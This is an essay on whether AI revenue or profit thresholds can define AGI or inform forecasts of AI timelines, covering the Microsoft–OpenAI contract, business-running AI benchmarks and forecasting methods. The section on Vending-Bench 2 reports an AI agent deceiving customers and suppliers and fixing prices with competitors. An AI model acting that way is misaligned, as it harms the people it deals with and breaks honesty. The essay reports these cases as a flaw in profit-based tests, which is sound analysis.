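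Microsoft itself has earned the entire sum in a single year without AGI. Its net profit in the year to June 2025 was about $102 billion, mostly from selling software and cloud computing. Apple and Alphabet have had years like that too. A profit of this size shows that a company sells something very many people want and that rivals find hard to copy. AGI could explain such a profit, but it has not been the explanation so far.

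Competition produces the opposite error. Suppose three companies each build AGI, and their systems together do work that employers used to pay $5 trillion a year for. The companies undercut each other until they charge a total of $500 billion a year, which just covers their computing costs. Customers save $4.5 trillion a year, and the companies make no profit. Low prices are also a reason to doubt revenue thresholds, but the companies in this example still have $500 billion in revenue. Profit is a worse measure because it can fall to zero while the AI is doing an enormous amount of work.

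The word "ability" helps only if the two sides agree on whether the imagined market includes competitors. OpenAI could argue that its AGI would earn $100 billion if no other company had one, and Microsoft could reply that another company did. The first company to build AGI might avoid this problem by earning the money before anyone caught up. At a profit of $200 billion a year, that would take six months.

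An AGI that nobody sells makes no profit, however capable it is. OpenAI's founders took this possibility seriously before Microsoft invested. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm that advised investors to think of their money as a donation because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's nonprofit board pays the investors their capped return and says goodbye. In the joke, a benevolent superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, capitalism ends, and nobody needs any Microsoft products.

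An AGI that a government kept for military planning would be a harder case, because nobody outside the government could estimate what it would earn. This matters a great deal to anyone who borrows the contract's definition to decide whether AGI exists, though not much for the contract itself, which is between two companies.

### Why a contract might still use profit

The clause is easier to defend as a rule for ending a business relationship. OpenAI had promised its investors a share of what it made before AGI, and reserved AGI for its mission. If its board could declare AGI whenever it liked, OpenAI could end the relationship just as its products were becoming profitable. The profit test prevented it from claiming "sufficient AGI" until the technology could make enough money to pay the investors in full. For that purpose, it makes sense to base the threshold on the caps on investors' returns.

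Microsoft had some reason to worry about an early declaration. The Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a programming agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had already said in a February 2025 podcast that a company's claim to have reached AGI was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft could have sued over a declaration it thought dishonest, but the case might have lasted years while the technology advanced.

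A judge would have had trouble with the charter's definition. The phrase "most economically valuable work" could refer to most tasks, most hours or most wages, and the charter doesn't specify whether the AI must outperform an average worker or an expert. Briggs (2025), in *CIO Talk*, considered alternatives including the Turing test, a set of reasoning puzzles, and Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels. He suspected that the answer would be a value judgement, based partly on test results and partly on how human the AI felt, which would make the clause difficult to resolve.

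Courts have plenty of experience with disputes about profit. When one company buys another, the buyer often agrees to pay more later if the business reaches a profit target. These agreements still lead to many lawsuits, and a Delaware judge once remarked that they tend to turn a disagreement about price into litigation about the outcome. But the parties can at least argue from accounts that both can read, and no accountant could draw up similar accounts to show whether an AI "outperforms humans".

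The 2023 clause lost much of this advantage because it depended on what a technology was able to earn. That is a matter of opinion, on which each side would have hired its own experts, whereas a court can check what a company has earned.

A test of profit already earned would have had problems too. Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing, so it could in principle have delayed AGI by charging more. OpenAI had also told its first investors that it was free to spend all its income on research, and a developer that did so might never show a profit. Allowing a forecast avoided both problems, and requiring Microsoft's agreement limited how optimistic the forecast could be. This was a reasonable bargain between two companies that did not fully trust each other, but it could not have settled a disagreement between them.

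Under the October 2025 terms, a panel of experts makes the judgement instead. A court can easily check whether a panel has voted, just as a forecasting question is easier to resolve when its author names a source in advance. But the panel's members still have to decide what AGI is, and comments by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the day of the announcement suggested that this would be hard. He described AGI as a process that would take years and had already begun, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. He thought it more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to define that, than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

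In the end the companies chose two dates and a maximum payment, which a court can check without an opinion about intelligence. They had more money at stake on the definition of AGI than anyone else, and they had good lawyers and full access to OpenAI's accounts, but they still decided to do without a definition. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to write a precise financial definition of AGI.

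### Giving one AI some money

A company's profit depends on its staff, brand and competitors as well as on its AI. A more direct test is to give a single AI a sum of money and measure what it earns. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

Briggs describes this as investing the money, but Suleyman's own version was narrower. The AI had to make the $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help, by finding a product, having a factory make it, and selling it. He presented this as a test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected before AGI.

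The difference matters because investing makes the test much easier to pass by luck. In a fair bet at odds of 9 to 1, a gambler who stakes $100,000 has a 10 percent chance of finishing with $1 million. If twenty people each gave an AI $100,000 and all twenty AIs made that bet, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Owners of successful AIs would publicise their results, but the other owners might not. A convincing trial would therefore need organisers to register every attempt in advance, or to require several successes in a row, since three such bets in a row would succeed by chance only one time in a thousand.

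Luck matters less in running a shop, but success still wouldn't show that the AI could do most jobs. It would also be hard to repeat at scale. The test requires a profit of $900,000, so OpenAI would have needed about 111,000 successes to make $100 billion. By then the AIs would mostly be competing with one another for the same customers.

### AI systems that run a small business

Researchers have tried smaller versions of the same idea. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced a simulation called Vending-Bench. A model gets $500 and a vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email, sets prices and tries to stay in business for months of simulated time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods. A person finished with $844 in a single attempt.

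Some runs went very badly, which the average does not show. In one, Claude misunderstood its deliveries, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models lost track of orders or stopped selling. Each step of the job was easy, but the models could not reliably keep doing the steps in a sensible order for months, which most human shopkeepers can do.

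Andon Labs and Anthropic then tried the task with real goods. In Project Vend, which ran for about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It looked for suppliers, chose the stock and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

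A Claude model had beaten a person in the simulation shortly before a newer one lost money in a real shop. This is probably partly because the simulated customers only responded to prices, whereas Anthropic's staff enjoyed asking for strange products and bargaining. A business has to deal with people who want its money, so a test without such people leaves out much of the work.

Both experiments later gave better results. In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase of Project Vend, in which it used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking customers and costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still talk the AI into bad ideas. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the AI to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation.

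Andon Labs also released a harder simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which suppliers may cheat and the business runs for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. This sixteenfold increase is larger than the tenfold increase in Suleyman's test, but the profit was about $7,500, and an AI would need about 120 such businesses to make the $900,000 that his test requires. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly eight times what the model made. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these sums are probably a poor guide to what the best AI could earn now.

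An AI can also raise its profit by cheating customers instead of serving them better, and the final balance would look the same. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never paid it, lied to suppliers about other offers, and agreed on prices with its competitors in a version of the test with several shops. A real company that did this would risk lawsuits and lose customers, but a short test might end before either happened.

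### The one-person billion-dollar company

Altman said in 2024 that he and some other technology executives had a betting pool on the year a one-person company would first be worth $1 billion. When asked in May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said this would happen in 2026. The idea is that AI would do the programming, marketing and customer service that a founder would otherwise hire hundreds of people to do.

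A one-person company worth $1 billion is less extreme than it sounds, because software companies were already getting close to that without modern AI. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp, which had about 55, for $19 billion two years later. WhatsApp's price was roughly $345 million per employee, about a third of the threshold, so an ordinary app with one very lucky founder might reach it.

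The best-known claim so far concerns Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi's founder had built the company with AI tools and that his brother was his only employee. Medvi had about $400 million in sales in 2025 and expected $1.8 billion in 2026.

Critics disputed nearly every part of the description. The company had two people, not one. The $1.8 billion was a sales forecast, whereas people who talk about billion-dollar companies usually mean valuation. Other firms provided the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, so a large part of each customer's payment went to businesses with many employees. Critics also objected to Medvi's advertising. AI seems to have replaced some of the website and marketing staff such a company would once have needed, but most of the medical work still required people, whom other firms employed.

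Any version of the test has this loophole. A founder could dismiss fifty employees, hire them back as contractors, and have a one-person company without using any AI. Value added per person would be a fairer measure than sales per employee, but the owner would have to publish what the company pays to other firms. A private company whose sales per employee look impressive has little reason to do that.

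## How much should crossing a revenue threshold change beliefs about AI timelines?

Crossing a revenue threshold is evidence that transformative AI is near only if the crossing would be more likely in that case than otherwise. Even enormous revenue that surprises nearly everyone may not meet this condition.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster, Ruth, gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030. If it will arrive by then, she thinks AI companies have a 90 percent chance of earning at least $300 billion in 2028. If it won't, she thinks they still have a 50 percent chance of earning that much by selling ordinary software. These numbers are invented.

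Ruth imagines 100 equally likely futures. Transformative AI arrives by 2030 in 20 of them, so her forecast is 20 percent. The companies pass the revenue threshold in 18 of those 20 futures and in 40 of the other 80. If she learns in 2029 that they passed, 58 futures remain possible, and transformative AI arrives in 18 of them, so her forecast rises to 31 percent. If she learns that they missed, 42 futures remain, and it arrives in 2 of them, so her forecast falls to 5 percent.

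It is quicker to calculate this with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of what Ruth observed if transformative AI is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. For a crossing, that is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Her 20 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.45, which is 31 percent again. For a miss, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, which divides her odds by five. A miss therefore changes her odds by a larger factor than a crossing does.

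The result depends heavily on how often the companies would cross anyway:

| Chance of crossing if transformative AI isn't coming | Likelihood ratio of a crossing | Ruth's forecast after a crossing | Ruth's forecast after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 5% |
| 85% | 1.06 | 21% | 14% |

In the last row Ruth expected a crossing either way, so a crossing raises her forecast by only one percentage point, while a miss would lower it by six. Her forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so a likely event can change it only a little, and less than the unlikely alternative would. For the same reason, someone who is nearly sure that revenue will pass some level, and plans to shorten their timelines when it does, should shorten them now.

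The size of an update can also be capped without estimating likelihoods. If someone gave an event a probability of p, learning that it happened can multiply their other probabilities by at most 1 ÷ p. For example, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, so she gave a 50 percent chance to anything higher. She gave 10 percent to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. Revenue above $110 billion could at most double that 10 percent, even if automation would have guaranteed the revenue. The latest combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone is $131 billion. By Cotra's numbers, that should still leave at least an 80 percent chance that nobody automates AI research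 to that degree this year.

### How the signal fails

Ruth's estimate that companies would cross the threshold half the time even without transformative AI includes every other way of earning $300 billion. The simplest is to sell a modest tool to many people. If 60 million office workers each had a $200 monthly subscription, the sellers would take in $144 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic do now. The subscription would equal 4 percent of a $60,000 salary, so the tool would cover its cost by saving a worker at that salary about an hour and a half a week.

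Subsidized prices, like those MoviePass charged, can have the same effect. If a developer spends $2 on computing for every $1 it charges, customers' willingness to pay $1 is poor evidence that the work is worth $2.

Deals between suppliers and customers can create revenue with no outside buyer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Thresholds based on Nvidia's sales, like the one Ege Erdil proposed, are the most exposed to this. Thresholds based on a developer's revenue are also exposed if the developer invests in startups that then buy its models.

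AI can also become more capable without bringing in more revenue. When prices fall, customers spend less in total if demand is inelastic, even though they use more. A business that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Slow adoption delays revenue by months or years, which matters more for a threshold in 2028 than for one in 2040.

Finally, a developer may not sell its best model. Suppose a company builds a very capable model, finds in internal tests that it doesn't reliably stay within its set limits, and cancels the release. The model then earns nothing from customers. Developers have more reason to hold a model back, or to keep it for their own research, if it is unusually capable. Revenue is therefore likely to understate the capabilities of the best models more often as the signal becomes more important.

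The two kinds of failure have different effects on Ruth's forecast:

| Ruth's view | Crossing if transformative AI is coming | Crossing if it isn't | After a crossing | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Revenue without capability is more common | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| Capability without revenue is more common | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |

If modest AI tools could easily earn the revenue, crossing the threshold is weaker evidence of transformative AI, but missing it is still strong evidence against. If developers might also hide or give away their best systems, a miss is weak evidence too. The main concern with a threshold that companies are close to passing, such as $100 billion a year for one company, is that a company could cross it without transformative capabilities. For thresholds in the trillions, the main concern is that transformative AI could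 arrive while revenue stays below them.

### What forecasters did as revenue grew

AI revenue in 2025 was almost twice what respondents to AI Digest's survey expected. Even a surprise this large favours neither short nor long timelines if people who held each view were equally surprised, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. To learn something about timelines from the result, we would need to know whether the two groups had forecast revenue differently.

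The published analysis of the survey divides respondents by timeline only for the benchmark questions. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later, but were no more accurate. The group with longer timelines had a slightly better average score (0.059 against −0.014), though this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A similar comparison would be worth making for the revenue forecasts.

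Individual forecasts offer a little evidence that people with short timelines expected more revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would earn more than $45 billion in 2026, which Anthropic is on course to do. Erdil, whose timelines are much longer, expected Nvidia's growth to slow, and so far it hasn't. These results favour short timelines somewhat, but both forecasts are well known and were picked after the event. Cotra also takes rapid progress seriously, and her forecast for 2025 was far too low.

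Epoch AI's analysis ends with the stronger conclusion that AI may be "an even bigger deal than we thought", because revenue beat the forecasts of respondents who were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. The revenue suggests that AI was becoming useful faster than either side had predicted. People whose long timelines rested on the belief that AI was not yet useful should shorten them, but those who think useful products are still far from general intelligence have less reason to, because strong sales were always compatible with their view.

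Forecasts of AI's arrival moved in different directions while revenue was growing. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $18 billion in August 2025 to $105 billion a year later. Within roughly that period:

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | date of "weakly general AI" | April 2027 (in August 2025) | August 2028 (in July 2026) |
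| Daniel Kokotajlo | date of an Automated Coder | late 2029 (around the end of 2025) | mid-2028 (in April 2026) |
| Expert panel | AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |
| Superforecaster panel | AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.50 (summer 2025) | 7.89 (spring 2026) |

The Metaculus date is a statistical summary of many people's forecasts, so there is no single stated reason for its 16-month delay. Much of the delay could come from the passing of time. The forecast put weakly general AI 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that it hadn't happened yet, and had still expected a 20-month wait, the date would have moved by 11 months. The question also has little to do with sales. To resolve it, one system has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and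 learn to play an old Atari game. Developers can earn a great deal of money without trying to build such a system.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that his median for an Automated Coder had moved more than a year earlier, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The first reason they listed was that they had switched to a newer version of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure estimates the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Their model did not yet use revenue.

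When the AI Futures Project added revenue and coding uplift to its model in August, its timelines became only slightly shorter. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the main effect was to make the group somewhat more confident. That would be expected if fast revenue growth was already roughly consistent with the group's beliefs. On 10 November the group published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". OpenAI's revenue had been nearly flat since September, so sales were probably not the main reason for the new date.

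The two panels in the table belong to the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys them regularly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the average forecast rose by a fraction of a level, and about three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. In the later survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

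People who agree on the numbers can also disagree about what they mean. In a survey from late 2025, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. Others thought that better AI agents would let companies raise their revenue dramatically without hiring. Those who see a bubble have little reason to change their timelines when revenue rises, at least until they are convinced that the increase will last.

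### Scoring a question before it resolves

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to measure how informative a question is likely to be. The method starts with an "ultimate question", whose answer people care about but won't learn for a long time. Experts then name earlier events that would change their forecasts on the ultimate question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

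The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability substantially. A typical interview produced a series of events for three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event raising the probability of extinction further. These linked events and probabilities form a conditional tree. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

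The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction, spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, mostly ones that had scored well, and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven worried experts each answered a random selection of the 13.

For each question, respondents estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Together with their original forecast of extinction, these answers also determine the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. The researchers could then calculate the question's value of information:

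value = P(event) × D(event) + P(no event) × D(no event)

D measures how far the outcome would move a forecast. If the forecast of extinction is p beforehand and q afterwards, then:

D = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is zero if the forecast doesn't change. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change minds. The highest value any question could have is that of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself. Dividing a question's value by that maximum gives the percentage of someone's uncertainty that they expect the question to remove.

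Ruth's threshold scores 12 percent if companies have a 50 percent chance of crossing it anyway, and two-thirds of that score comes from the possibility that they don't cross it. If their chance of crossing it anyway is 85 percent, the score drops to 0.4 percent.

The researchers did score a revenue question. It concerned whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would at least double over each two-year period from 2023 to 2030. The two groups rated it as follows:

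| | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 7 | 5 |
| Chance that revenue keeps doubling | 33% | 17% |
| Effect on the chance of extinction if it does | × 2.5 | × 1.2 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Rank among questions for 2030 | 2nd of 8 | 4th of 7 |

The superforecasters gave extinction an average chance of 0.25 percent, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 0.6 percent. The experts' average was 17 percent, and multiplying that by 1.2 gives about 20 percent. Taken at face value, these averages imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 1.25 for the experts.

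The revenue question scored higher than some questions about AI's abilities. One of these, based on a famous bet about whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, scored only 0.27 percent with the superforecasters and 0.15 percent with the experts. But both groups ranked revenue below a question on whether AI systems would deny large numbers of people access to voting, travel, housing or their own bank accounts.

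These ratings are weak evidence about which questions are most informative. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant in either group, and for every question at least one person in each group thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. The revenue question's high rank among superforecasters seems to reflect a few strong opinions. When the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, the question's rating was almost exactly average. The question was included in the longer survey because colleagues standing in for the worried experts had rated it the most informative for 2030, but the experts themselves ranked it in the middle.

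A question about AI that buys things on its own ranked last with the superforecasters, at 0.02 percent, but second for 2030 with the four experts who answered it. It could resolve yes in three ways, one of which was for products that make complex purchasing decisions to earn $10 billion in revenue or attract a million users. The researchers had picked the question at random from the low-scoring half of their list.

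The ultimate question in this study was about extinction, and a revenue question could be much more or less informative about timelines. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, but unsure whether it will be dangerous, may learn a lot from AI revenue about when it will arrive but nothing about extinction. This might explain why the experts learned less from the question than the superforecasters did, although with 12 respondents in total the difference could also be chance.

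The institute later put some of its questions on forecasting sites. On Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders put the chance of extinction at 13 percent if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5 percent if it doesn't. That was the smallest gap among four pairs of forecasts. The largest, 66 percent against 4 percent, was for an AI catastrophe followed by an inadequate response. Very few people traded, so these forecasts are hardly worth interpreting. The overall chance of extinction has to lie between the two forecasts in every pair, which makes it at most 13 percent according to the revenue pair and at least 13 percent according to a pair on AI systems that seek power.

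### Writing a more informative question

The doubling question has so far been easier to satisfy than either group expected. Doubling every two years requires 41 percent annual growth, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown about sixtyfold since the start of 2024. But the question would resolve no if revenue rose a hundredfold by 2028 and then levelled off. It also relies on estimates from four market research firms, and a doubling reported by any one of them is enough. A more informative question would separate the outcomes that forecasters care about and use a better source.

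The threshold should be set at a level where people who expect transformative AI soon and people who expect it later disagree about whether revenue will reach it. An organiser could find that level by first asking both groups for their revenue forecasts. If 85 percent of one group and 90 percent of the other expect companies to pass $300 billion, the result will do little to show which group is right about timelines.

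Asking for an amount is better than asking whether revenue passes a single threshold. Suppose that Ruth has these expectations for 2028, which match her original ones for $300 billion:

| Revenue in 2028 | Chance if transformative AI is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ruth's forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $300 billion | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| $300 billion to $1 trillion | 40% | 45% | 18% |
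| $1 trillion or more | 50% | 5% | 71% |

If Ruth hears only that revenue passed $300 billion, her forecast rises to 31 percent. If she then learns that revenue was $500 billion, her forecast falls to 18 percent, slightly below where she began. By the institute's measure, learning whether revenue passed $300 billion removes 12 percent of her uncertainty, and learning whether it passed $1 trillion removes 21 percent. Learning which of the three ranges it fell into removes 26 percent.

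Adding a second condition can rule out ordinary success. McCaslin and colleagues note that experts often joined several weak signals with "and" to make a stronger one. Suppose Ruth's question also requires the leading AI company to have cut its programming staff by half, and she gives this an 80 percent chance if transformative AI is coming and 20 percent if it isn't. If the two conditions are independent in each case, the chance of both is 72 percent if transformative AI is coming and 10 percent if it isn't. A yes would then raise her forecast to 64 percent instead of 31.

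One of the institute's 75 questions used revenue in this way. Its definition of AGI required a single system to answer exam questions well in every subject of a large test, to learn a difficult Atari game quickly, and to earn its developers at least $100 million or provide comparable value. The revenue condition excludes a system that does well on tests but nobody wants to use. Because comparable value also counts, a system that a government or charity gives away can still qualify.

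Rules about which sales count can remove other false signals. For example, a question could exclude sales to companies in which the seller has invested. As with subsidies, though, private companies may not publish the figures needed to apply the rule.

The worried experts expected questions about 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9 percent of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63 percent for questions about 2030. But an answer in 2050 can't help someone who has to decide what to do in 2030. To inform beliefs about timelines, a threshold also has to come due before transformative AI has made the answer obvious.

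Forecasting sites can also ask directly how much a result would change people's minds. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) does this for extinction, with pairs of questions on how likely it is if an earlier event happens and if it doesn't. A similar pair could cover the chance of transformative AI by 2035 if AI revenue passes $1 trillion in 2028, and if it doesn't. Forecasters would then record their interpretations before anyone knew the revenue, when they would be less tempted to fit them to the result. Their forecasts might still be poor. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent answers, and implied that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone.
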